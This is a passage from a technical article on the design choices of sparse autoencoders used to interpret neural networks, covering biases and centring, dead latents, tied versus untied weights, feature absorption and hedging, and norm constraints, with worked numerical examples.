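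- With weight 1 and bias −0.5, it rebuilds x as x − 0.5, which is always too low.
- With weight 1.2 and the same bias, it rebuilds x as 1.44x − 0.6, which is correct only near x = 1.36.
- With weight 1 and no bias, it rebuilds every positive x exactly.

Konda and colleagues' alternative is essentially JumpReLU with one fixed threshold θ for all latents. With θ = 0.5, the pentagon's readings would be 1 for the correct latent and 0 for the rest. After training, they dropped the threshold too and used a plain ReLU.

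The approach did best on data that varied in many dimensions at once. On videos of rotating random dots, it learned regular rotation patterns, while a standard regularised autoencoder learned nothing distinguishable from noise. In recognising human actions in film clips, the thresholded version reached an average precision of 50.4, against 45.2 for the regularised autoencoder. On small photographs, the two were nearly equal, with 64.1% accuracy for the thresholded version after further training with labels and 63.9% for the regularised autoencoder, which such training did not improve.

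These scores come from classifiers that used all the latents together, so they don't show whether any single latent matched a feature. Training also kept a threshold, so the results are evidence against using a bias to lower readings, but not against having a rule that decides which latents fire.

An SAE that relies on a penalty for sparsity usually needs its encoder bias to achieve it. *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn Sparse Representation?* (2015) finds that a penalty makes latents sparser mainly by lowering their biases. When the penalty did not lower the biases, strengthening it did not change sparsity.

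The theory of signal recovery gives a different picture of the ideal bias. Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery*, assume that independent, sparse, non-negative features generate the data. They prove that a one-pass ReLU encoder approximately recovers the features' strengths if its weight vectors have length 1, are nearly at right angles to each other, and give readings of:

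h_i = ReLU(w_i·(x − mean of x) + mean of h_i)

Most of the bias in this formula centres the data. For a feature that is present in 10% of activations with an average strength of 1, the constant that remains after centring is only 0.1. But the proof limits the average error across all latents, so it allows many small false readings. Someone who reads each firing as a sign that a feature is present would want a stricter threshold.

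### The centring bias and dead latents

Centring matters most when activations share a large offset. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on a range of networks. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Simon and colleagues trace the difference to coordinates that are large and nearly constant across inputs.

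Before training, the SAE's biases are zero, so a latent's input is w·x. If μ is the mean activation, this splits into two terms:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The term w·μ is the same for every input, and only w·(x − μ) depends on the input. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate gets a constant 10 and fires on every input, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets a constant −10 and never fires.

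The size of the problem depends on the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. Simon and colleagues derive the share of latents that start out dead as follows:

- The encoder rows start as random vectors of length 1. Across latents, w·μ is therefore roughly normal, with a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d, where d is the number of coordinates.
- Across inputs, a latent's varying term has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d.
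- Among N inputs, the largest upward swing in the varying term is about C standard deviations. For N = 100,000, C is 4.26.
- A latent never fires if its constant term lies further below zero than this largest swing can make up, which means below −C‖σ‖/√d.

Dividing this limit by the standard deviation of w·μ cancels d and gives:

share of latents dead under ReLU = Φ(−C/γ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The share can't exceed 50%, because about half of the random rows point towards the mean. With TopK, a latent must also rank among the top k on at least one input. For k = 64 and 8,192 latents, the share that never does so is approximately Φ(2.42 − C/γ) when γ is large.

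| γ | C/γ | Dead under ReLU | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.26 | about 1 in 100,000 | γ too small for the approximation |
| 8 | 0.53 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 0.28 | 39% | 98% |

Simon and colleagues compared γ with the share of dead latents at initialization in 454 model-layer pairs from 19 networks that process language, images, proteins or DNA. The rank correlation was 0.82 under ReLU and 0.89 under TopK. The ReLU formula overestimates deaths when activations have occasional extreme values. In one layer of ESM3, a protein model, the largest swing was typically 8 standard deviations instead of 4.26, so rare inputs activated latents that the formula counts as dead.

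In principle, the centring bias can learn μ during training and remove the constant term. To test its role, Simon and colleagues froze the bias at its initial value of zero, which amounts to removing it, in some runs on synthetic activations with γ = 20. Latents that had lost the TopK competition revived within about 200,000 steps with or without a learned bias, because the winning latents' readings fell. But latents whose inputs were always negative never revived when the bias was frozen. A latent that never fires receives no training signal for its own weights, so only the bias can lift its input above zero.

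A learned bias moves toward the mean slowly. After two million steps, it had covered about 90% of the distance at γ = 20, but only 50–70% at γ of 30 or more. On AlphaFold3, ESM3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, it had covered less than 0.3% after 100,000 steps. The centring bias in these SAEs could have prevented features from dying, but it moved so little during training that it had almost no effect. Two SAEs with the same formula may therefore differ greatly in what they find, depending on where the bias starts.

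Starting the bias at the centre of the activations avoids the delay. On AlphaFold3, it cut the share of latents that were dead before training began from 98% to less than 5%. On ESM3, where that share had been 83%, it left almost none dead. It made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia, where γ is low. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents also had good matches for 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents had good matches for only 73. The concepts missing from the uncentred SAE are a clear case of construct underrepresentation, because the network and its activations were the same for both.

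Subtracting the centre from the activations before training has the same effect on a latent's starting input as a learned centring bias, so it can make that bias unnecessary. This supports Patil and colleagues' decision to drop the bias after giving every coordinate a mean of zero.

The choice of centre matters, though. In one layer of ModernBERT, a text model, 55% of latents were dead without centring and 89% after centring on the ordinary mean, which a few extreme tokens had pulled away from the rest. Centring on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all activations, left none dead. Centring alone may also not be enough. In the genomic model Evo1, where a few directions hold nearly all the variance, it reduced the share of latents dead at initialization only from 96% to 73%.

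### What a decoder bias can absorb

Keeping a bias can also cause distortions. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on activations that contained two independent features at right angles. The first, f₁, was present 25% of the time and the second, f₂, 20% of the time, each with strength 1 when present. The latent learned f₁ correctly. The decoder bias learned f₂ at a strength of 0.2, although the activations had no constant offset.

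The value of 0.2 minimizes the average squared error. Without a bias, the SAE misses f₂ completely in the 20% of activations that contain it, for an average error of 0.2. Adding 0.2 of f₂ to every reconstruction gives an error of 0.8² = 0.64 when the feature is present and 0.2² = 0.04 when it is absent, which averages 0.16. However, this also adds some of f₂ to the 80% of activations that lack it. A researcher who took the decoder bias for a neutral background would miss that it is a blend of features for which the SAE has no latents.

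Deleting the bias may not solve this. Suppose the latent still fires exactly when f₁ is present. On those inputs, f₂ has an average strength of 0.2, so the decoder column with the lowest error is f₁ + 0.2f₂, which cuts the average error along f₂ from 0.2 to 0.19. The contamination then moves into the latent's direction, where it does more harm to anyone who uses that direction to edit the network.

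Subtracting a fixed mean can also leave an error that a learned bias could correct. The mean of these activations is 0.25f₁ + 0.2f₂, so after subtraction an activation without f₁ lies at −0.25 along f₁. The latent can't reconstruct this value because its output is never negative, but a learned decoder bias can supply it by adding −0.25f₁. The error is small for rare features, since a feature present 1% of the time shifts the mean by only 1% of its strength. Still, it is a reason to start a learned bias at the centre and let training adjust it, instead of subtracting the mean and deleting the bias.

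### Few direct comparisons

Researchers have seldom removed a bias from one of these tools while keeping everything else the same. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* includes one such test. A sparse autoencoder with a bias and one without did not differ significantly in reconstruction error, in how many latents fired or in how well the latents matched the true features. An encoder with an extra hidden layer matched the true features better without a bias, but more of its latents were active.

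Each synthetic activation in the test had eight numbers and combined three of 16 features. The features' strengths came from a normal distribution centred on zero, so the mean activation and γ were both zero, leaving nothing for a centring bias to correct. The result is therefore little evidence about AlphaFold3 or ESM3, though it agrees with the small effect of centring on GPT-2.

The evidence is even weaker for transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of part of a network from that part's input. Simon and colleagues suggest that centring may help transcoders, but they did not test this. The input and output usually have different means, so a single centring vector can't serve both the encoder and the decoder as it does in an SAE. Removing the output bias would force latents to rebuild the output's mean, even if the input were perfectly centred.

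The logit lens applies a language model's final decoding step to an earlier layer to see which words it would predict from that layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens had a systematic error of around 4 to 5 bits in most layers of the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B. One correction is to add a learned vector, or offset, to the activation before decoding. The tuned lens adds an offset and also multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, and it had a much lower systematic error than the logit lens. Because the tuned lens makes both changes, this improvement doesn't show how much the offset contributes.

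*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) keeps the tuned lens's offset but reduces its matrix to one scaling factor per coordinate, so the lens can't rotate activations. In four of six models, the readout from this lens was slightly less readable than the one from the plain logit lens.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) deliberately removes biases from the network it studies, rather than from the interpretability tool. To see which moves a chess-playing network favours at a given layer, it deletes everything that later layers would add, including their biases. It notes that these biases might only translate between the layers' coordinate systems, or might hold general knowledge of chess. Deleting them could understate a layer's knowledge in the first case, while in the second it prevents knowledge from later layers being attributed to an earlier one. Whether a bias matters therefore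 depends on what the researcher wants to measure.

### When removal is harmless

A probe does not need an intercept if the researcher wants only a direction and finds it by a method that cancels shared offsets. If the probe also has to assign labels, centring the data can safely replace the intercept only when the mean is a good place for the boundary. Suppose 90% of activations are in a class centred on 4 and 10% are in a class centred on 6, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The overall mean is 4.2. A boundary at 4.2 mislabels about 34% of the larger class, while a boundary at 5 mislabels about 2%.

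An SAE can do without an encoder bias if another rule decides which latents fire. TopK and JumpReLU both provide such a rule, although TopK compares latents with each other and can't give each latent its own fixed threshold. A ReLU SAE that relies on an L1 penalty has no substitute for the bias.

Whether removing the centring bias changes what an SAE measures depends on the activations. If the encoder bias remains, it can absorb the encoder's share of the centring bias, but the decoder still needs a constant unless the activations are already centred. If the SAE has no encoder bias either, researchers can quickly check γ before training. The ReLU formula gives about 2% dead latents at γ = 2 and 30% at γ = 8. Researchers should first rescale the activations to equal length, because a few very long ones inflate σ and hide the offset. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, layers with a higher γ had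 fewer dead latents, contrary to the formula, until Simon and colleagues rescaled the activations.

The offset also has to be the same for all inputs a study compares. If a coordinate is always 10 for recipes and 13 for news, and the data contain equal numbers of each, subtracting the overall mean of 11.5 leaves −1.5 for recipes and 1.5 for news. Every latent with a weight on that coordinate will then respond differently to the two kinds of text, even when the feature it should track is equally strong in both. Calculating a separate mean for each kind of input shows this difference in offset before training.

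## Tying the encoder to the decoder

The argument for tying has two premises: a feature has one direction in activation space, and the direction that represents a feature also detects it best. If both are true, a latent needs only one vector. But a tied SAE can't compute a function that needs two different vectors for one latent.

Liu and Deng reject the first premise. They treat a latent as a pair of vectors, each of which may have its own meaning, because the encoder reads from the network's activations and the decoder writes to them. They compared encoder rows with the vectors that a language model uses for input words, and decoder columns with the vectors it uses to score possible next words. In Llama-3.1-8B, encoder rows often matched a coherent group of words in early layers but seldom in later ones. The share of decoder columns with a match rose from near zero in the first layers to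 over 50% in the last. However, Llama has different vectors for input and output words, so the two tests differed in more than the choice of encoder or decoder. Gemma 2 uses the same word vectors for both, and its encoder and decoder match rates followed similar curves across the layers.

### Detecting features that overlap

The second premise holds if an activation contains one feature plus noise equally strong in every direction, because the noise then affects all detectors of length 1 equally, and the one that points along the feature gives the strongest reading. The premise also holds if every other feature is at right angles to the one of interest, but under superposition the features can't all be at right angles to each other.

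For example, two features might have the unit-length directions f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. A tied latent for the first feature uses (1, 0) as its encoder row. Its reading is 0.5 when only the first feature is present at strength 0.5, but 0.6 when only the second is present at strength 1. Any threshold low enough to pass the correct reading therefore also passes the false one.

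An untied latent can keep f₁ as its decoder column and use a different encoder row:

(f₁ − 0.6f₂) / 0.64 = (1, −0.75)

This vector is the same as the probe that was unaffected by the difference between news and recipes. Its output is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so any threshold between those values separates the two cases.

However, the new encoder row has length 1.25, so random noise in the activation changes its reading 25% more than the tied latent's. Suppose the second feature is present at strength 1 in 20% of activations, independently of the first, and a bias removes its average effect. The untied detector then has the smaller average squared error only if the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation below 0.32. The untied detector's sensitivity to noise also grows with the overlap. For a cosine of c, the encoder row needs a length of 1/√(1 − c²), which is 1.05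 at a cosine of 0.3 and 2.3 at a cosine of 0.9.

TopK can sometimes make a separate encoder unnecessary. With k = 1 and tied weights, only the highest-scoring latent fires. In the first case, this is the latent for f₂, which scores 1 while the latent for f₁ scores 0.6. In the second case, it is the latent for f₁, which scores 0.5 while the latent for f₂ scores 0.3. With k = 2, both latents fire in both cases, so TopK no longer solves the problem.

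Bricken and colleagues said they kept the encoder and decoder weights separate because of interference. When two latents in their SAEs had similar decoder columns, their encoder rows pointed further apart, which reduced crosstalk between the features. In construct validity terms, separate weights can remove construct-irrelevant variance from a latent's readings.

### Feature absorption

Separate weights can also make an SAE worse at identifying features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives an example from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. One latent detects words that begin with S, with an F1 of 0.81. On "short", a latent for that specific word fires instead, even though a linear probe detects the initial S and the model can spell the word.

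The "short" latent carries the missing information. Its cosine with the probe's direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly on that word, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction. Deleting it harmed the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than deleting any other latent did. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent's vector, deleting what remained had no significant effect.

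A small model shows why training favours this arrangement. Let f₁ be a general feature, the parent, and f₂ a specific feature, the child, which never occurs without the parent. Both directions now have length 1 and are at right angles. The parent is present in 25% of activations and the child in 5%, always at strength 1. An SAE with two latents could use f₁ and f₂ for both encoding and decoding. But an untied SAE could also use these weights:

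- The first latent has encoder row f₁ − f₂ and decoder column f₁.
- The second latent has encoder row f₂ and decoder column f₁ + f₂.

Both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly. They differ in which latents fire:

| Features present | Share of activations | Readings with the true directions | Readings with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| parent only | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
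| parent and child | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Average sum of readings | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Absorption lowers the L1 penalty by a sixth without adding any error. Chanin and colleagues also prove that training can reach absorption gradually. If the first encoder row is f₁ − δf₂ and the second decoder column is f₂ + δf₁, the reconstruction is exact for every δ between 0 and 1, and each increase in δ lowers the penalty. With decoder columns of length 1, the second latent has to activate at 1.41 instead of 1, so absorption still lowers the penalty, but by about 0.03 instead of 0.05.

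They trained SAEs with four latents on data of this kind, which had four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. When all the features were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one feature could occur only with another, the SAE learned the absorbing weights for that pair and the correct weights for the other two features.

Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied slightly, the SAE needed the parent's latent to correct for the variation. That latent activated at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, but did not activate when the parent's strength was 0.75. A weaker form of this pattern appeared when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, so absorption does not require a perfect hierarchy. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs trained on language models, reports that partial absorption is common in those SAEs too.

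### What tying does to absorption

Tying rules out the absorbing weights, because f₁ − f₂ would have to be a decoder column as well as an encoder row. In 2024 some of the same researchers trained a tied SAE on the four-feature data, and it recovered all four directions. They then packed ten features into nine dimensions, so that each direction had a cosine of about 0.1 or −0.1 with every other. An untied SAE still showed absorption, while a tied one again recovered every direction. The tied SAE's reconstruction was no longer exact, as expected from the overlap example. With a cosine of 0.1, a false reading is a tenth of the feature that causes it, so a small threshold can remove it with little loss. The experiment does not show how tying performs on features that overlap as much as the pair with a cosine of 0.6.

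The effect of tying also depends on how often the child accompanies the parent. In a tied SAE with two latents, vectors of length 1, no biases and exact reconstruction, the two vectors must be either f₁ and f₂ or that pair turned by the same angle, up to 45 degrees. At 45 degrees they are (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2. The parent alone then activates both latents at 0.71, while the parent and child together activate only the second, at 1.41. The first latent therefore stops firing when the child is present, much as it does under absorption.

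In the four-feature data, this would raise the average penalty from 0.30 to 0.35, so the penalty favours the true directions. But if the child were present in 15% of activations instead of 5%, the average penalty would be 0.40 for the true directions and still 0.35 for the turned ones. The turned pair has the lower penalty whenever the child is present in more than about 41% of the activations that contain the parent. Tying should therefore help most with a case like "short", which is a tiny share of all words beginning with S, and less with a child that is nearly as common as its parent.

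### Absorption or interference?

An encoder row that causes absorption can be identical to one that removes interference. If a researcher takes the absorbing SAE's decoder columns, f₁ and f₁ + f₂ (cosine 0.71), to be the network's real features, the formula for the untied detector gives f₁ − f₂ as the encoder row that detects the first without interference from the second. The SAE learned this same row.

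The activations can't settle the matter either. A parent that appears alone in 20% of cases and with its child in 5% produces the same activations as two overlapping features that never occur together, one present in 20% of cases and the other in 5%. The first latent misses a fifth of the cases it should detect under the first description, but makes no mistakes under the second. A tied SAE favours the first description because tying works best when features are nearly at right angles to each other, which is an assumption about the network and not a result from the SAE.

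Choosing between the descriptions requires evidence from outside the SAE. For "short", the probe and the deletion experiment provide that evidence by showing that the model uses the same direction for "short" as for other words beginning with S. Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder might help detect absorption, but they note that the mismatch may have other causes, and interference is one.

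Their absorption score follows the same logic as the "short" example:

- For each letter, they train a linear probe on the activations and find the latent that best predicts the letter. They add further latents as long as each raises F1 by more than 0.03, so that an ordinary split, such as separate latents for capital and small L, does not count as absorption.
- They collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
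- They estimate how much deleting each other latent would harm the model's spelling of those words. A word counts as absorbed if one latent's effect is clearly the largest and its direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's.

The score is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe gets right. Every SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones, and SAEs with more latents or fewer active latents showed more of it. The score probably understates the problem, because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the missing direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already copied the first letter to another position in the text. The version in *SAEBench* also scores partial absorption.

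### Feature hedging

Tying can prevent absorption because absorption changes a parent latent's encoder row but leaves its decoder column correct. Feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features into one latent, changes both in the same way, so tying does not prevent it.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with a single latent on a parent feature and a child feature at right angles. The child appeared a fifth of the time that the parent did. When the features were independent, only the decoder bias had picked up the second one, but here the latent combined the parent's direction with some of the child's. In both the encoder and the decoder, the latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with the parent.

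They also calculated the loss for a tied SAE with one latent, which shows directly that tying leaves the problem in place. Let the parent appear alone in 30% of activations and with its child in 10%. A latent that points exactly along the parent misses the child completely, for an average squared error of 0.1. If the latent turns by an angle θ towards the child, the average error becomes:

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

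The error is lowest, at 0.07, when the angle is about 17 degrees. At that angle, the latent reconstructs the parent slightly wrongly when the parent appears alone, but the gain on the other activations is larger. If the parent appears alone in 10% of activations and with the child in 30%, the best angle is about 40 degrees. Adding an L1 penalty barely changed the best mixture in either case.

The penalty does help with some weaker correlations. When the child could appear without the parent but was twice as likely to appear when the parent was present, a strong enough penalty removed the hedging, because a latent that contained some of the child would also fire on the child alone. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and the penalty had no effect. An SAE with two latents learned the features correctly in both cases,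 so the hedging came from having too few latents and not from the correlation alone.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both the original and the enlarged version on the same 250 million tokens. If an old latent had been hedging on a feature, it should lose part of its direction once a new latent takes over that feature. They measured how far the old decoder columns moved along the new latents' directions and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. They looked only at the decoder because absorption can also change the encoder.

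They ran this test on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The Gemma SAEs had 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much worse in those with 4,096 or fewer, but even the largest showed some. In one case, they added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192. The new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used in those links and for other purposes. These SAEs started with equal encoder and decoder vectors, but training could change them separately, so the results do not show how much a tied SAE would hedge.

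Reducing the number of latents is a poor way to avoid absorption because it increases hedging. The same trade-off affects Matryoshka SAEs. Their nested training discourages absorption, but each inner group of latents is in effect a small SAE, so it also hedges.

Absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent's encoder row and hedging adds it, so a suitable weight on the inner group's loss can make the two errors cancel. In a toy model with three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 made them cancel almost perfectly. When the children occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's appearances, no single weight suited all three. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each inner group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several test scores over both a standard SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, and the absorption score remained good. This weighting reduces absorption without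 requiring the encoder to equal the decoder.

### How far apart the two vectors are in practice

Liu and Deng measured the cosine between each latent's encoder and decoder vectors in public SAEs. In Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, the average was about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. In Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were well below Gemma Scope's at every depth.

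These cosines show that training does not make the two vectors equal when they are untied, but not that the vectors should differ. In the overlap example, the encoder row (1, −0.75) reads the feature perfectly and has a cosine of exactly 0.8 with its decoder column. In the absorption example, both latents have an encoder-decoder cosine of 0.71. An average of 0.8 could therefore reflect useful interference removal, absorption or both.

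A low average can also come from latents that have not learned anything useful. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) measured the inner product of each latent's encoder row and decoder column, which they call the alignment score. Unlike the cosine, this score depends on the vectors' lengths, but it stays the same if the encoder row is doubled and the decoder column is halved. In SAEs for Pythia-70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma-2-2B, the scores clustered near 0 and near 1.

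Latents with higher scores were more likely to have a close match in a second, larger SAE (correlation 0.65). Scores correlated less strongly with how well a language model could explain the latent (0.32). Brzozowski and Chung conjecture that latents with scores near or below zero are artefacts of training. If so, part of the gap between encoders and decoders is not caused by interference or absorption.

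### Fixing only the inner product

A simple case shows why we would expect a score of 1. Suppose an SAE has one latent and no biases, and it reconstructs an activation x exactly. Then x must be a multiple of the decoder column, and the encoder must return that multiple, so the inner product of the encoder row and the decoder column must be 1.

Brzozowski and Chung build this condition into every latent. Training adjusts a free vector a and the decoder column v, and the encoder row w is:

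w = a + αv, where α = (1 − a·v) / ‖v‖²

For example, if v = (1, 0) and a = (0.7, −0.75), then α is 0.3 and w is (1, −0.75), the encoder row that removes interference in the overlap example. Tying would force w to equal (1, 0). Aligned training fixes only the part of the encoder row that lies along the decoder column, so the rest can still cancel interference from other features.

Alignment still restricts an SAE's latents. An aligned SAE can't contain a latent with an encoder row of zeros and a positive bias, which can supply a missing constant, because such a latent has a score of 0. An aligned latent also can't compensate for shrinkage by increasing its encoder-decoder inner product above 1.

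Brzozowski and Chung compared tied, aligned and standard SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Tying reduced dead latents but made reconstruction worse, while aligned training improved both. In standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 20% of the latents were dead, and aligned training cut this to almost none. Aligned SAEs trained from different seeds also had more similar decoder columns. The improvements in reconstruction and dead latents remained with ten times as much training data (500 million tokens).

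They also tested whether the latents separate two properties that occur together. A classifier first learns to predict, say, a person's profession from data in which profession and gender are perfectly correlated. The researchers then delete the latents that carry gender and check how well the classifier predicts profession on balanced data. On Pythia, aligned SAEs did better at every sparsity. On Gemma, standard SAEs were slightly better with up to about 110 active latents, and aligned SAEs were better beyond that.

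None of this shows that aligned training reduces absorption. In the parent and child model, the inner product of f₁ − f₂ and f₁ is 1, as is the inner product of f₂ and f₁ + f₂. The absorbing weights therefore satisfy the constraint, as do all the partial steps towards them. Aligned training could even help an SAE reach these weights by removing other problems that hinder training. The constraint also makes the alignment score useless for judging these SAEs, since every latent scores 1 whether or not it matches a feature.

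### Tied SAEs on language models

The measured effect of tying depends partly on which activations researchers use. Cunningham and colleagues found no loss of performance on the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to, but some loss on activations inside MLP layers, the blocks that process each position in the text separately. Bricken and colleagues worked with MLP activations, which may explain why they kept their weights separate in 2023 while Cunningham and colleagues tied theirs. The type of activation does not fully explain the differing results, though, because Brzozowski and Chung found that tying worsened reconstruction on the residual stream.

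Researchers still build tied SAEs. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, ties the weights and limits the number of nonzero entries in each decoder column, which makes the SAE much smaller. On Pythia-70M, a version with 200 nonzero entries out of 512 in each column had a relative error of 0.415, against 0.342 for a standard untied SAE. Two language models rated 25 latents from each SAE for coherence from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.72 and 3.59, too close to distinguish.

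The higher error could come from the missing entries or from the tied encoder. In another test, Mendoza-Smith kept each trained decoder but replaced the encoder with a version of matching pursuit. In a single run, this lowered the tied SAE's error from 0.415 to 0.344 and the untied one's from 0.343 to 0.270. The two errors fell by almost the same amount, which suggests that tying didn't make the encoder much worse, since replacing a much worse encoder should have helped the tied SAE more. Training with a tied encoder could still have produced a worse decoder.

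The coherence ratings provide little evidence about absorption, because the judges saw only the 15 passages on which each latent fired most strongly. The "starts with S" latent would look perfectly coherent in this test, even though it fails to fire on "short".

No one appears to have measured how tying affects absorption in a language model, although the toy results have suggested the experiment since 2024 and a test for absorption exists. Cunningham and colleagues published their tied SAEs a year before anyone defined an absorption score. Brzozowski and Chung compare tied and untied SAEs on reconstruction, its effect on the model's predictions, and dead latents, and Mendoza-Smith adds the coherence ratings.

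An absorption score alone would also unfairly favour tied SAEs, because it counts the words a latent misses but not the words on which it fires by mistake. In the overlap example, it would not count the tied latent's false reading of 0.6. A fair comparison would train tied and untied SAEs on the same activations with the same number of active latents, and report each latent's precision as well as its absorption. If tying lowered both, it would have reduced construct underrepresentation but increased construct-irrelevant variance.

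## Constraining norms

Norm constraints exist mainly to stop training from lowering the L1 penalty by shrinking readings and lengthening decoder columns to compensate. An untied ReLU SAE can do this without changing its output. In the earlier worked example, dividing the first latent's encoder row and bias by 10 lowers its reading from 2.5 to 0.25, and multiplying its decoder column by 10 keeps its contribution to the output the same. The latent still fires on the same activations because dividing the ReLU's input by 10 doesn't change the input's sign.

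Penalties other than L1 have this loophole too. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) shows that rescaling can bring any smooth penalty with its minimum at zero arbitrarily close to that minimum, so some rule has to fix the scale.

### Ways to fix the scale

The usual rule holds every decoder column at length 1. An untied ReLU SAE can still compute all the same reconstructions under this rule, because a column of length 3 can be divided by 3 if the encoder row and bias are multiplied by 3. The rule therefore changes only the unit of each latent's readings. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) applies this conversion to finished SAEs, rescaling the encoder weights and biases so that the output stays the same. Only columns of length zero can't be converted, and in an ordinary SAE a latent with such a column contributes nothing to the output.

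During training, Patil and colleagues reset every column to length 1 after each step. Brzozowski and Chung point out that this needs careful coordination with Adam, a common training algorithm that keeps running averages of past gradients. They use a different rule, which leaves the columns free and multiplies each reading by the length of its column before adding up the penalty:

penalty = λ Σ zᵢ‖vᵢ‖

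Here zᵢ is a latent's reading and vᵢ is its decoder column. In the example, the penalty is 2.5 both before rescaling (2.5 × 1) and after it (0.25 × 10), so rescaling does not lower it. Their aligned training needs a rule like this because it does not fix the scale.

The weighted penalty and the unit-length rule give the same loss to the same reconstruction, so the same SAE is best under both. Training may still reach different solutions under each. Under the weighted penalty, column lengths are free, so a researcher also has to multiply each reading by its column's length before comparing latents.

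A penalty on the squared size of the weights is another way to stop the decoder from growing. Jedryszek and Crook note that combining it with unit-length columns changes its effect. The decoder's share of the penalty becomes constant, so the penalty acts only on the encoder. Adding the unit-length rule to an SAE with such a penalty therefore does more than rescale its features.

### When length decides what fires

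A tied latent uses the same vector for its encoder row and decoder column, so rescaling that vector changes what the SAE computes. Halving it halves both the latent's input and what each unit of its activation adds to the output. Fixing the vector's length therefore removes functions that the SAE could otherwise compute. In the earlier example of a single tied latent, raising the weight from 1 to 1.2 partly made up for the negative bias, and a unit-length rule forbids this.

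Under TopK, the length of a latent's encoder row affects whether TopK keeps that latent. For example, an SAE with k = 1 has two latents. The first has (1, 0) as both its encoder row and its decoder column, and the second has (0, 1) as both. On a centred activation of (3, 0.5), the first latent scores 3 and the second scores 0.5, so the SAE reconstructs (3, 0) with a squared error of 0.25. Dividing the first latent's encoder row by 10 and multiplying its decoder column by 10 lowers its score to 0.3. TopK then keeps the second latent instead, and the SAE reconstructs (0, 0.5) with a squared error of 9. The same edit made no difference to the output of a ReLU SAE.

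Holding the columns at length 1 is therefore a restriction in a TopK SAE that ranks latents by their raw scores. It ensures that the k selected latents are the ones that contribute most to the output, which is a reasonable way to choose them. Otherwise, a latent could have a high score and still contribute little. A TopK SAE can also select the largest contributions without fixing the lengths, by multiplying each score by its column's length before ranking. Rescaling then no longer changes which latents are selected.

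Training can also go wrong if the lengths of the encoder rows are free to change. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) studies SAEs that score latents by cosine similarity, so that an activation's length alone doesn't raise the scores. When the SAEs normalised the activations but not the encoder rows, the rows' lengths drifted during training and came to largely determine which latents were selected. One such SAE explained only 30% of the variance, and 93.5% of its latents were dead. Fixing the rows at length 1 prevented this. The unit-length rules made little difference in a variant that limited readings to between 0 and 1 and rescaled the reconstruction to the original activation's length.

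### Shrinkage

Fixing the scale stops training from evading the L1 penalty, but the penalty still lowers the readings. Let a feature have strength a, and let one latent with a column of length 1 point exactly along it. If the latent reads z, the loss is:

(a − z)² + λz

The slope of this loss with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero when:

z = a − λ/2

If a is less than λ/2, the best reading is zero. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 3 reads 2.5, one of strength 1 reads 0.5, and one of strength 0.4 reads 0. A bias of −0.5 produces these readings, so the latent in the worked example was already the best one for λ = 1.

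The amount lost is the same at every strength, so weak features lose the largest share. If two SAEs are trained with λ = 1 and λ = 2, the readings for features strong enough to fire in both rise at the same rate, but they are 0.5 lower in the second SAE. In the terms of measurement invariance, the two SAEs have equal loadings but different intercepts for these features. A feature of strength 0.8 appears only in the first SAE.

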